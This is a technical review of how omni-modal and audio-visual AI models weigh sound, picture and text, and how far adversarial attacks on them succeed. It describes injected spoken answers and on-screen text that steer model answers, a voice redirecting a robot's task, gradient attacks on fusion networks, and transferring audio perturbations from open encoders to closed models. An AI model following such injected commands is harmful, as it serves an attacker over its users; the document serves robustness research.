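In most comparisons, models rely on sound least, but results differ on whether they rely most on text or vision. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten omni-modal models 1,000 examples in which a sentence, an image and a sound pointed to three different answers. They asked what each example was mainly about, without naming a stream. Eight models chose the image more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 82% of the time. Qwen3-Omni and one other model chose the text 52% of the time. No model chose the sound more than 21% of the time.

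*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) replaced one of three sources (video, sound or text) while the other two still agreed. In the test with AI-generated video and sound, the average accuracy of ten models fell from 90.0% to 89.3% with false sound, 83.9% with false video and 70.5% with false text. The models may have coped with false sound mainly by giving sound little weight, since accuracy was just 36.4% when sound was the only correct source.

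Text may have mattered more in this study because it was a descriptive passage, whereas Yan and colleagues used a single short sentence. The wording of the question also matters. Qwen3-Omni slightly preferred text when the question named no stream, but on MMA-Bench, where the questions were about the visual content, a false caption lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 points. The same kind of caption cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 76.68% to 37.81%, so the influence of text also varies between models.

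A model can follow false text over audio even when it can recognize the audio accurately. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone. When false text contradicted the recording, it followed the text in 16.6% of cases, but in only 1.6% when a transcript replaced the recording.

### Misleading speech and on-screen text

Tianle Chen and Deepti Ghadiyaram, who also worked on MMA-Bench, tested more deliberate deception in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*. They either added a synthetic voice that repeats a wrong answer throughout the clip, with the original soundtrack still audible underneath, or printed the wrong answer on the frames. Their attack success rate is the share of all answers that match the attacker's choice, so it is above zero even on clean clips.

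One of the benchmarks, WorldSense, has multiple-choice questions that involve both sound and picture. The voice says "The answer is" and then the text of a wrong option. The table shows the effect of speech alone.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with speech | Attacker's option, clean | Attacker's option, with speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 48.71% | 24.10% | 17.67% | 60.57% |
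| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 55.72% | 24.87% | 14.35% | 61.39% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.27% | 37.22% | 9.53% | 43.41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.13% | 51.74% | 10.03% | 32.18% |
| PandaGPT | 29.48% | 29.40% | 25.27% | 25.75% |

Speech alone raised the rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash from 9.53% to 43.41%, although the abstract gives these figures straight after mentioning both speech and on-screen text. On-screen text alone raised it to 56.72%. Chen and Ghadiyaram do not report a combined attack on WorldSense.

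The Qwen and Gemini models all picked the attacker's option more often than the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so loss of information can't explain these results. The extra noise doesn't explain them either, since Qwen2.5-Omni picked that option 16% to 17% of the time with random noise or unrelated speech. PandaGPT's apparent resistance is probably due to its poor understanding of speech.

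On MMA-Bench, the voice only names a wrong object, as in "This is an object of horse". Chen and Ghadiyaram also tested this speech together with on-screen text naming the same wrong class.

| Model and question | Speech | On-screen text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, visual | 24.27% | 50.34% | 83.13% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, sound | 34.93% | 46.17% | 83.43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, visual | 2.43% | 5.80% | 9.27% |
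| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, sound | 6.23% | 10.23% | 19.85% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, visual | 0.76% | 2.60% | 2.60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, sound | 6.69% | 12.21% | 17.71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, visual | 0.15% | 1.53% | 1.22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sound | 1.67% | 2.60% | 5.65% |

The combined attack alters both streams, although most of the picture is still visible. When the voice and the text named different wrong classes, Qwen2.5-Omni's answers to visual questions matched the text in 57.59% of cases and the voice in 20.51%.

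The Gemini models resisted much better on MMA-Bench than on WorldSense. MMA-Bench has far more possible answers, its questions name a stream, and the added speech doesn't claim to give the answer, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. The content of the speech does matter. On WorldSense, a voice that gave only the letter of a wrong option steered Qwen2.5-Omni to that option in 23.16% of cases. The rate rose to 64.03% when the voice read out the option and 81.82% when another language model wrote the spoken line.

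### A cat and a voice that says "horse"

Take a video of a cat to which an attacker has added a voice saying "horse". The user asks which animal is visible.

The language model receives one sequence of vectors from the encoders and projectors, E = [E_video, E_audio, E_text], although many models interleave the video and audio parts. The video vectors represent a cat. The audio vectors probably represent the word "horse", because developers train these models to transcribe speech.

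At the position where the answer will begin, the model compares a query vector q with a key vector k_i for each earlier position i, and computes the attention weights

w_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d),

where d is now the length of these vectors. It uses the weights to add up information from all the positions. In a simplified model with one such step, let the video positions get a total weight of 0.20 and the speech 0.10, with the rest going to the text. If a full unit of weight on the video would add 10 to the score for "cat", and a full unit on the speech would add 15 to the score for "horse", the scores are 2.0 and 1.5. With only these two candidates, "cat" has a probability of 62%.

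If the weight on the speech rises to 0.15, the score for "horse" becomes 2.25 and its probability becomes 56%. The model then answers "horse" even though it still attends more to the video.

Chen and Ghadiyaram looked for this kind of influence inside Qwen2.5-Omni by scoring each option at every layer on 113 WorldSense questions. They compared the change in the score of the attacker's option with the average change for the other wrong options. The difference was near zero in the early layers, but by layer 25 of 28 it favoured the attacker's option on 105 questions, including 27 of the 28 that the model answered correctly both with and without the attack. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure all of the influence, because the voice can raise the score for "horse" without changing the answer from "cat".

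In another test, with questions about the sound, a misleading sentence lowered accuracy from 55% to 23% whether it came early or late in the clip. The late sentence received 50.6% of the attention to audio and the early one 42.8%, so the extra attention did not lower accuracy further. A harmless sentence received 32% to 39% of the attention, but accuracy fell only to 48% to 51%.

### When following the voice is correct

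An answer that matches the voice can be correct. The user may want to know what someone said, and narration often supplies facts that the picture can't show.

The wording of the question can separate these cases. If the user asks what the cat video shows, "horse" is wrong whatever the voice says. Qwen2.5-Omni followed the voice on 24.27% of such questions, and those answers are clearly errors. Questions about the sound are more ambiguous because the added voice is part of the sound. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed the voice on 6.69% of sound questions but only 0.76% of visual questions.

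WorldSense results are harder to judge because the benchmark's questions don't specify which stream to use. Some of the 43.41% may reflect a reasonable assumption that a narrator is telling the truth, although most people would be suspicious of a voice that announces the answer to a question they have just asked. Ambiguity is probably not the main cause, because when Chen and Ghadiyaram added an instruction to treat spoken or written directions about how to answer as untrusted, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate fell only from 60.57% to 58.80%. Fine-tuning on attacked clips helped more.

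Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026), in *One Waveform, Two Stories*, tested this using only audio. They combined recordings of everyday sounds with true or false spoken claims, then asked models about the sounds. When models had to identify a sound, their accuracy was 24.8 to 46.5 percentage points lower with false claims than with true ones, depending on the model. Models also made errors about the order of two sounds when the voice began only after both had ended, so the errors were not simply due to the voice drowning out the sounds. *DEAF* (2026) similarly reports that audio models register the acoustic evidence but answer according to the words.

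Wang and colleagues also count how often an answer matches the false claim, separately from accuracy. This matters because telling a model to rely on the background sounds sometimes made it repeat the claim less often without making it more accurate. For the cat video, a tester could ask which animal is visible, which animal the voice names and which animal is audible apart from the voice. If the cat meows, the right answers are "cat", "horse" and "cat". A model that answers "horse" to all three questions is not distinguishing what the voice says from what the video and the other sounds show.

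Better wording doesn't help when two commands conflict. Chen and Ghadiyaram had Qwen2.5-Omni choose a robot's task from camera images and a spoken instruction, then added a voice naming a different task. The model chose the attacker's task in 50 of 200 trials, and in 140 when the front camera's image also showed the command as text. An unrelated sentence had no effect. Both commands were spoken, and the setup did not indicate whose voice the model should obey.

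Al Nazi and colleagues tested models on cases where video, sound and text all disagreed. Human annotators judged that the model should abstain from answering in about 98% of these cases. Gemini 2.5 abstained in about 60%, and VideoLLaMA 2 in about 15%.

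## Comparing pretrained models with task-specific fusion networks

Task-specific fusion networks usually fail when an attacker alters one of their streams, often so badly that a network without that stream would do better. Only one published study appears to have run the same single-stream attack on a pretrained audio-visual encoder and on omni-modal models. The omni-modal models lost almost no accuracy, but the attack on them was probably too weak to show that they are robust.

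### Fusion networks with one stream under attack

Tian and Xu tested their networks on three datasets: MIT-MUSIC (solos on 11 instruments), Kinetics-Sounds (27 kinds of human action) and AVE (28 kinds of event). They capped changes at 0.06 in either stream. They used two attacks, FGSM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which is similar to PGD except that each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. They also trained networks on a single stream, and the accuracy of these networks estimates the remaining-stream accuracy.

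| Dataset | Attacked stream | No attack | FGSM | MIM | Network with only the clean stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | Sound | 88.46% | 51.92% | 20.19% | 81.73% |
| MIT-MUSIC | Picture | 88.46% | 45.19% | 16.35% | 59.62% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Sound | 72.42% | 36.40% | 11.18% | 66.08% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | Picture | 72.42% | 26.35% | 9.63% | 35.99% |
| AVE | Sound | 70.40% | 40.55% | 15.17% | 65.17% |
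| AVE | Picture | 70.40% | 24.88% | 10.20% | 29.85% |

In every row, the fusion network under attack does worse than a network that uses only the clean stream. The clean stream still gives some protection. On MIT-MUSIC, a sound-only network scored 0% under FGSM, while the fusion network scored 51.92% because it also had the picture. When the sound is under attack, adding the picture therefore helps, but using the picture alone would help more.

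The cap allowed audible changes to the sound. On a clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, a constant perturbation of ±0.06 is only 4.4 dB weaker than the clip. Accuracy also varied with how the network merged its features. Across five fusion methods on MIT-MUSIC, accuracy under an FGSM attack on the sound ranged from 28.85% to 51.92%, although the test set had only 104 videos, so each one counts for about a percentage point.

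A fusion network with three streams can still fail when only one is attacked. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues attacked a network that recognises kitchen actions from video frames, sound and optical flow (the motion between frames). Ten steps of PGD on any one stream cut its accuracy from 30.2% to 0.0%, even though the other two streams were clean. A network trained without sound scored 25.6%, so nearly all of the damage from the audio attack came from the misleading input, not from the loss of useful sound. Another network used video, sound and text to tell positive from negative opinions in film reviews. Attacking the sound cut its accuracy from 79.82% to 56.92%, where guessing gives 50%, while a network without sound scored 78.64%. The attacks could change pixels by at most 8/256 and audio features by at most 0.8,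 but these limits are on different scales.

One fusion network withstood an attack on its audio input. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, tested it on a 34-class version of Kinetics-Sounds with 20-step PGD attacks. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.6% when they attacked the audio and to 6.6% when they attacked the video. They conclude that video dominates the network's decisions on this dataset, so it probably resisted the audio attack because it made little use of the audio.

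The same design behaved differently on AudioSet, where sound matters more. Its mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model ranks the right labels first) fell from 0.427 to 0.310 under an attack on the sound and to 0.339 under an attack on the video. A sound-only network scored 0.383 without any attack, so the fusion network with attacked video again did worse than a network using sound alone.

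Li and colleagues capped the ℓ2 norm of the changes at 0.1. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the cap limits the total change rather than the change to each value. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and a clip has 2.4 million values, an evenly spread change of this size alters each value by 0.00006, or about one-sixtieth of a brightness level. Saving the clip as an ordinary video would erase a change this small. The inputs may have been scaled differently, but the example shows how hard it is to compare this budget with Tian and Xu's 0.06.

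*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent study of attacks on fusion networks, trained eight networks on Kinetics-Sounds with different image branches, audio branches and fusion methods. Its strongest attack succeeded on an average of 95.2% of clips, but it altered both streams, so the networks had no clean stream to use. The only single-stream test removed random stretches of up to 30% of a clip's video or sound. Removing video lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points more than removing the same share of the sound, which suggests that these networks also depended mainly on the picture.

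### CAV-MAE and two omni-modal models

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct comparison in *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*. They attacked the video and left the sound clean in CAV-MAE, VideoLLaMA 2 (version 2.1) and VITA 1.5, an open model built for live conversation with speech and video. The two omni-modal models have about 7 billion parameters each, 44 times as many as CAV-MAE. They tested these two models as released and after fine-tuning on the task.

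The clips came from Kinetics50, which has 50 human action classes and about 2,500 test clips, and VGGSound, which has 309 event classes and about 14,000 test clips. The video is more informative in Kinetics50, and the audio is more informative in VGGSound. The table shows accuracy with a cap of 0.01.

| Model | Kinetics50, clean | FGSM | PGD | VGGSound, clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
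| CAV-MAE | 82.3% | 43.2% | 31.4% | 65.5% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| VideoLLaMA 2, as released | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| VideoLLaMA 2, fine-tuned | 78.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 63.1% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| VITA 1.5, as released | 70.5% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 29.8% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| VITA 1.5, fine-tuned | 84.3% | 83.6% | 84.1% | 32.0% | 31.6% | 31.3% |

FGSM's attack success rate against CAV-MAE on Kinetics50 is (82.3 − 43.2) / 82.3, or 47.5%, which matches the published figure. PGD raised the rate to 61.8%. No rate exceeded 3.3% for the omni-modal models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these models are more robust than traditional ones, and suggest that the models' audio-visual ability and language model may be the reason.

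A clean soundtrack did not protect CAV-MAE, a pretrained encoder, from attacks on the picture. With sound alone, it classified 46.0% of Kinetics50 clips and 51.9% of VGGSound clips correctly. With the picture altered by PGD, it scored only 31.4% and 36.3%, so the altered picture caused it to misclassify at least 14.6% of all Kinetics50 clips and 15.6% of all VGGSound clips that it classified correctly from sound alone.

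Zhao and colleagues also tested the models with visible random noise on the video, which provides a useful control.

| Model on Kinetics50 | Clean | Sound alone | Gaussian noise on the video | PGD on the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | 82.3% | 46.0% | 46.8% | 31.4% |
| VideoLLaMA 2, fine-tuned | 78.9% | 17.1% | 26.6% | 77.3% |
| VITA 1.5, fine-tuned | 83.6% | 9.9% | 20.5% | 84.1% |

Noise in the picture reduced CAV-MAE's score to almost exactly what it was with sound alone, so the noise removed the picture's contribution but, on balance, did no further harm. The adversarial perturbation was much smaller but reduced the score below the sound-only level.

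The omni-modal models show the reverse pattern. They recognise few of these actions from sound alone (VideoLLaMA 2 answers only 17.1% of the clips correctly), and noise on the video removed most of their accuracy. Under PGD they kept nearly all of their accuracy. The clean soundtrack can't explain this, so the perturbation must have left most of the visual information intact.

### Was the attack strong enough?

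Several details suggest that the search failed to find perturbations that would disturb the omni-modal models' visual features, though those features may instead be unusually hard to disturb.

A working PGD attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM, since it updates the perturbation ten times instead of once. In three of the eight omni-modal comparisons, it did less. The differences are tiny and could be chance, but the nine extra steps achieved nothing in those cases. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeated steps did not always beat a single step on fusion networks, so the problem isn't unique to language models.

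The update rule that Zhao and colleagues print for PGD may explain this. Each step adds 0.5 times the gradient, whereas standard PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and a step size of 0.5 searches poorly either way. If the gradient at some pixel is 0.0001, a step moves the pixel by 0.00005, and ten similar steps move it by 0.0005, one-twentieth of the cap. If they actually used the sign, a step of 0.5 is fifty times the cap, so every pixel would jump to one end of its permitted range at each step and could never settle in between.

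Small gradients are especially likely when a model is confident. If it gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss is −log p, and the gradient with respect to that answer's score is −(1 − p). This is −0.1 at p = 0.9 and −0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so a search that uses the raw gradient would take steps a thousand times smaller on a clip with the higher probability. FGSM avoids this because it uses only the gradient's sign, but its single step relies on the loss being nearly linear.

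The loss also differs between the models. CAV-MAE assigns a score to each class, so cross-entropy compares the right class with all the others. The usual loss for a language model sums the losses on the answer's tokens, each computed given the correct earlier tokens. If the answer is "dribbling basketball" and no other option begins with "dribbling", then "basketball" is nearly certain after the first word. Only the first word distinguishes this answer from the other options, so an attack that raises the loss on the second word may not change the answer.

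How each model samples video frames could also matter. CAV-MAE normally takes a single frame, while a language model takes several and may choose them differently. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) warns that perturbing only certain frames may fail against a model that samples others. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025), Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that an attack that picked frames by the amount of motion in them succeeded on 27.93% of questions for the first Video-LLaMA. The rate rose to 64.14% when they perturbed the frames the model actually used and altered whole frames instead of parts of them. Zhao and colleagues do not specify how each model sampled its frames.

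They also don't specify the scale of the cap. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a cap of 0.01 allows a change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. Many image encoders first divide pixel values by roughly 0.25, and on that scale 0.01 allows a change of only about 0.6 of a level. If the cap applies after this step, the same cap can therefore allow different pixel changes for different models.

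Zhao and colleagues attribute the low rates to the complexity of language models, which they say makes black-box attacks difficult. But FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks. Zhao and colleagues do not make clear whether they computed a perturbation on one model and used it on the others. If they did, the low rates would show only that the perturbation did not transfer. They also did not test whether random noise under the same cap of 0.01 would change just as many answers.

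They did not alter the audio because each model's audio processing includes steps that block gradients. Hussain and colleagues later computed gradients through VideoLLaMA 2's audio branch, so the obstacle was a limitation of the software. Their audio attack shows that the model is not robust in general.

### Do scale and a language model help?

Stronger attacks on similar models contradict the idea that a language model confers robustness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested attacks on LLaVA-1.5, which connects CLIP's image encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model. The attacks capped changes at 4 or 8 brightness levels and used improved versions of PGD, alone and in combination. The standard model's performance fell to nearly zero. Although the attacks used gradients from the whole model, Malik and colleagues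 found that the weakness spreads mainly through the image encoder. The language model receives information about the image only through the encoder's features, which already describe the wrong thing.

They also tried several image encoders that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples. Those trained on a very large set of image–text pairs gave the best protection, while smaller ones trained only on labelled photographs transferred poorly to the language model. A large encoder with ordinary pretraining gave almost no protection. So scale may help when the training data include attacks, but VideoLLaMA 2 and VITA had no such training, as far as their developers have described.

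Malik and colleagues also found that the standard model recovered most of its performance when they applied strong random transformations to the attacked picture just before the model processed it. The attacker in this test did not know about the transformations. A perturbation can evidently stop working if the model receives a slightly different picture from the one the attacker optimised. This bears on the scores in the comparison with CAV-MAE, because resizing, compressing or resampling a video after the attack could have the same effect by accident and make a vulnerable model look robust.

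Zhang and colleagues tested VideoLLaMA 2 directly, on a small scale. They computed perturbations of both streams on their fusion networks, gave 100 of the resulting clips to VideoLLaMA 2, and asked it to name the main object making the sound. Their own attack fooled it on 74 clips, and an older method fooled it on 41. Neither attack used VideoLLaMA 2's gradients, so a competent attack with access to them should do better. However, they altered the sound as well as the video, and they did not report the perturbation budget or how many of the 100 clips the model gets wrong without an attack. The difference of 33 clips between the two methods is more informative than either count, because errors on clean clips would affect both counts.

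Huang and colleagues found a similar sign that white-box tests can understate the danger. Perturbations computed on BLIP-2, a model for still images, succeeded on 74.91% of questions for the first Video-LLaMA, compared with 64.14% for perturbations computed with Video-LLaMA's own gradients. A better search with full access to the model should at least match a perturbation transferred from another model. These tests used only questions about the video, so they don't measure whether sound would have helped.

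The comparison with CAV-MAE can't show the effect of pretraining either. Zhao and colleagues call CAV-MAE a traditional model, but both kinds of model they compare are pretrained. Even Tian and Xu's networks used an image branch with pretrained weights. None of these researchers attacked the same network with and without self-supervised pretraining, which would show what the pretraining does.

Results from different studies are a poor substitute for a direct comparison. FGSM attacks on the visual input turned 64% of correct answers wrong in Tian and Xu's network on Kinetics-Sounds and 47.5% in CAV-MAE on Kinetics50. However, the perturbation limit was nominally six times as high for Tian and Xu's network, and the clips and classes differed. LanguageBind, a large shared-embedding encoder, lost most of its accuracy to small perturbations in the tests described earlier. Pretraining and scale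 therefore don't guarantee robustness, though they might still reduce the damage from a given attack.

### Natural corruption in AVRobustBench

There is more evidence about ordinary damage to sound and picture. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to both streams at once. In the rain condition, drops cover the picture while the sound of rain covers the soundtrack. Other conditions include smoke with sirens, crowds, and a rotated picture with gaps in the sound.

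They report two measures. If A is a model's clean accuracy and A′ its accuracy on corrupted clips, both in per cent, then

absolute robustness = 1 − (A − A′)/100

relative robustness = 1 − (A − A′)/A = A′/A.

Absolute robustness favours models that are already inaccurate on clean data. Wav2CLIP, which adds sound to CLIP's vector space, had a mean average precision of only 3.14 out of 100 on clean AudioSet clips and 1.74 on corrupted ones. Its absolute robustness is 0.98, close to the maximum, although it lost 45% of its performance. Its relative robustness of 0.55 describes the result better.

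The table shows accuracy at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Model | VGGSound, corrupted | Relative robustness | Kinetics-Sounds, corrupted | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 27.41% | 0.42 | 48.06% | 0.62 |
| CAV-MAE | 35.54% | 0.54 | 58.15% | 0.66 |
| EquiAV | 33.78% | 0.55 | 63.73% | 0.74 |
| AudioCLIP | 11.14% | 0.41 | 23.57% | 0.46 |
| ImageBind | 10.25% | 0.36 | 26.82% | 0.51 |
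| Wav2CLIP | 4.99% | 0.21 | 17.25% | 0.33 |

Maharana and colleagues call the first three models supervised and the last three self-supervised, but these labels are misleading. Two models in the first group, CAV-MAE and EquiAV, had self-supervised pretraining and were then fine-tuned on labelled clips from the dataset in question. The last three had no such fine-tuning and had to match each clip to a class name. The gap between the groups therefore reflects fine-tuning more than pretraining, and it doesn't show that self-supervised learning makes models fragile.

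Within the first group, CAV-MAE and EquiAV kept a larger share of their accuracy than UAVM, which passes sound and picture through a shared transformer one at a time. This is consistent with the idea that self-supervised audio-visual pretraining helps with ordinary damage. But UAVM also has a different architecture, and Maharana and colleagues attribute its weakness to the lack of exchange between the streams.

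CAV-MAE was also tested with one stream corrupted at a time. On VGGSound, it lost 9.46 points with corrupted video, 15.02 with corrupted sound, and about 30 with both corrupted. The joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate ones, so each clean stream made up for some of the damage to the other. The same was true on Kinetics-Sounds, where it lost 12.64 points with corrupted video, 7.07 with corrupted sound, and 29.95 with both corrupted.

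This is good evidence that a clean stream helps against natural corruption, but it does not carry over to attacks. CAV-MAE still classified 56.04% of VGGSound clips correctly when the video had severe natural corruption. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, where its clean accuracy was also 65.5%, a PGD perturbation capped at 0.01 lowered its accuracy to 36.3%. The perturbation, which people would hardly see, reduced accuracy about three times as much as the obvious corruption did.

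### A fair comparison

To find out what pretraining or a language model contributes, a tester needs pairs of models that differ in only one respect. Three pairs would answer most of the question:

- CAV-MAE's architecture with random starting weights, and the same architecture with its pretrained weights, both fine-tuned on the same labelled clips.
- The encoders of an omni-modal model with a small classifier on top, and the same encoders with the language model.
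- Two omni-modal models with the same encoders and language models of different sizes.

VGGSound would be a suitable dataset because many of its clips are recognisable from either stream. All the models should receive the same clips and class list. The tester should run the attack once with identical frames for every model and once with each model's own frame sampling. Perturbing every frame in the file prevents a model from passing the test only because it sampled unperturbed frames.

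The budget should apply to the video file and the waveform, before any model resizes or rescales them. For video, the tester can try caps of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels on the change to each pixel. *VMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for video models, used a cap of 8 levels in this way. For sound, a fixed SI-SNR for each clip is fairer than a fixed cap, and 20 and 30 dB would be reasonable starting levels. Pixel changes and decibels have no natural common scale, so the results can rank models under the same attack but can't show whether sound or picture is the weaker stream.

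The loss should be the same for classifiers and language models. One way is to give every class name c a score, the average log-probability of its m fragments:

s_c = (1/m) Σ_j log p(c_j | c_1, …, c_{j−1}, a, v, q).

For a classifier, s_c is simply its usual score for the class. The attacker then maximises the margin

max_{c ≠ y} s_c − s_y,

and the model is wrong as soon as this is positive. Unlike −log p, the margin doesn't flatten out when the model is confident. Taking the class with the highest score as the model's answer also avoids replies that fit no class. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a man talks at his desk, and the model ignores the written question and offers to help him. Scoring all 309 names at every step would be slow for a language model, but the tester could limit the search to the ten strongest rivals on the clean clip and score the full list at the end.

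Equal effort means using the same number of steps and restarts for every model, even though each step takes more compute on a larger one. Taking 100 steps from each of five random starting points on 1,000 clips requires 500,000 runs of the model. At the speeds Zhao and colleagues measured, this takes about 6 hours on one GPU for CAV-MAE and 74 hours for VideoLLaMA 2. Computing the gradients as well would take perhaps three times as long. With 1,000 clips, chance can move a success rate near 50% by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

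Simple checks would reveal a failed search. PGD should beat FGSM, and accuracy should keep falling as the cap rises, approaching zero at a very high cap. The tester should also try each model's perturbations on all the others. If a perturbation made for another model works better than the model's own, as it did for Video-LLaMA, the attack on the model being tested needs more work. The tester should score each clip by the model's worst result across all attacks, as in AutoAttack.

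Testers should run the three controls described earlier with every attack, so that they can report how much a stream improves performance when it is clean and how much it reduces performance when an attacker controls it. A model that ignores sound, like Li and colleagues' network on Kinetics-Sounds, would then score about zero on both measures, which would distinguish it from a robust model that uses sound.

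The figures for CAV-MAE on VGGSound show how to use these two numbers. A clean picture adds 13.6 points to what the model achieves with sound alone, and a picture under PGD attack takes away 15.6. If an attacker alters a share r of the clips, the picture is worth having as long as

13.6 · (1 − r) > 15.6 · r,

which holds while r is below about 47%. A system that meets few attackers should keep the camera on. One that filters uploads from people who want to deceive it might do better with the sound alone, at least until they start to attack the sound instead.

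## Testing whether attacks on audio-only models carry over

Most of the attacks described so far require the attacked model's weights, which many attackers don't have because developers offer models such as Gemini and Qwen3.5-Omni only through an online interface. But many audio-only models are free to download. An attacker could compute a perturbation on one of these, the surrogate, and add it to the soundtrack of a video that an omni-modal model, the target, will process.

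No published study appears to have tested whether attacks on audio-only models carry over to audio-visual or omni-modal models. The closest evidence comes from attacks that transfer between audio-only models, between models that take video, or from a model that takes video to one that doesn't.

### Why a perturbation may fail on the target

In the earlier linear example, the sound favours the correct class by 0.8 and the picture by 0.6, and a perturbation computed on the model itself lowers the audio term by 1.6. Suppose the attacker instead uses a surrogate whose weights are the same size but have the same sign as the target's for only a share p of the audio samples. At the remaining samples, the perturbation helps the correct class. The total shift is then

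(2p − 1) · 1.6.

The table shows the margin that remains for the correct class. The model answers wrongly when it is negative.

| Share of matching signs, p | Shift | Margin, sound only | Margin, sound and clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.60 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 1.28 | −0.48 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

At 90%, the perturbation fools an audio-only target but not one that also processes video. So an attack that transfers between two audio-only models may fail on an omni-modal one, either because the encoders differ too much or because the omni-modal model gives more weight to the video than to the audio. A tester has to remove the video to find out which.

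How closely two encoders agree depends on their origin and training. The target may use the surrogate's encoder unchanged, a related encoder that shares its origin or training method, or an unrelated one.

### Where the audio encoders come from

The Qwen team initialized Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder with the weights of Whisper-large-v3 and trained it further. For Qwen3-Omni, the team trained a new encoder, the Audio Transformer (AuT), from scratch on 20 million hours of labelled audio. According to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 90% of this was speech recognition data and 10% was for understanding other aspects of audio.

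Hussain and colleagues list both Qwen2.5-Omni and its successor as having a "Whisper-style" encoder, which is true of the general design but not of the weights. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) notes that AuT, the successor's encoder, also differs from Whisper in its first layers and in how its attention is divided into blocks. There is therefore a clearer reason to expect a perturbation computed on Whisper to transfer to Qwen2.5-Omni than to its successor.

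Even Qwen2.5-Omni uses a modified version of Whisper's encoder. The encoder was trained further, and it processes sound in two-second blocks, while Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time. Even with the same weights, an encoder can produce different features for the same moment of sound if it processes that moment with different surrounding audio.

Qwen3-ASR, a speech recogniser from the same team as Qwen3-Omni, may be a closer surrogate for it. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the recogniser's first two training stages as identical to those of Qwen3-Omni. However, it reports that the encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio, twice the figure in the Qwen3-Omni report, so the two models may have different encoder weights.

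Qwen3.5-Omni uses yet another encoder, trained from scratch on 40 million hours of audio. Its link to Qwen3-ASR is less direct. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* states that Qwen3-ASR generated the paired training data. An encoder that learns from another model's transcripts might pick up some of that model's weaknesses, but nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

VideoLLaMA 2 uses BEATs, an encoder for general sounds. SALMONN, a language model that takes sound but no video, combines BEATs with Whisper. An attacker could therefore find a plausible audio-only surrogate for each of these targets, although the surrogate's encoder might not exactly match the target's.

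Developers have a financial reason to keep reusing encoders. *Whisper-AuT* adapts Whisper's encoder to a wider mix of sounds, which costs far less than training a new one. This reuse produces related encoders with slightly different weights.

### When the encoder is the same

Let E be an audio encoder that the surrogate and the target share, and let g stand for the rest of the target, which also receives the video v and the question q. Suppose the attacker finds a perturbation that brings the features of the soundtrack a close to those of some other recording t. Then, provided g is not too sensitive to the small remaining difference,

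g(E(a + δ), v, q) ≈ g(E(t), v, q).

The target responds roughly as if someone had replaced the soundtrack with t. The clean video is on both sides of the formula, so it protects the model about as well as it would if the soundtrack were openly replaced. The earlier tests with mismatched clips and misleading speech, which both lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy, therefore give a rough estimate of the attack's effect. An attack that doesn't imitate a natural recording could do more damage.

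Ziv and colleagues provide the best evidence that an attacker can control a language model through its encoder alone. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder is Whisper-large-v3. For each of three phrases, they generated a spoken version and searched for a universal perturbation that would make the encoder's features for any speech resemble those for the phrase. The search used gradients from the encoder but not from the language model.

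They computed the perturbations, capped at 0.02, on one collection of read speech and tested them on 1,000 recordings from each of three others. The table shows how often the model's transcript matched the attacker's phrase.

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-style speech, three accents | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| More difficult read speech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
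| One-second commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

For "Hey Qwen", they also counted common misspellings. The results measure what the model transcribed, not whether it would carry out a command.

Leaving out the language model halved the memory needed and made the search 3.7 times as fast. Ziv and colleagues compared the two approaches only on memory and speed, so it is unclear whether using the whole model's gradients would have raised the success rate.

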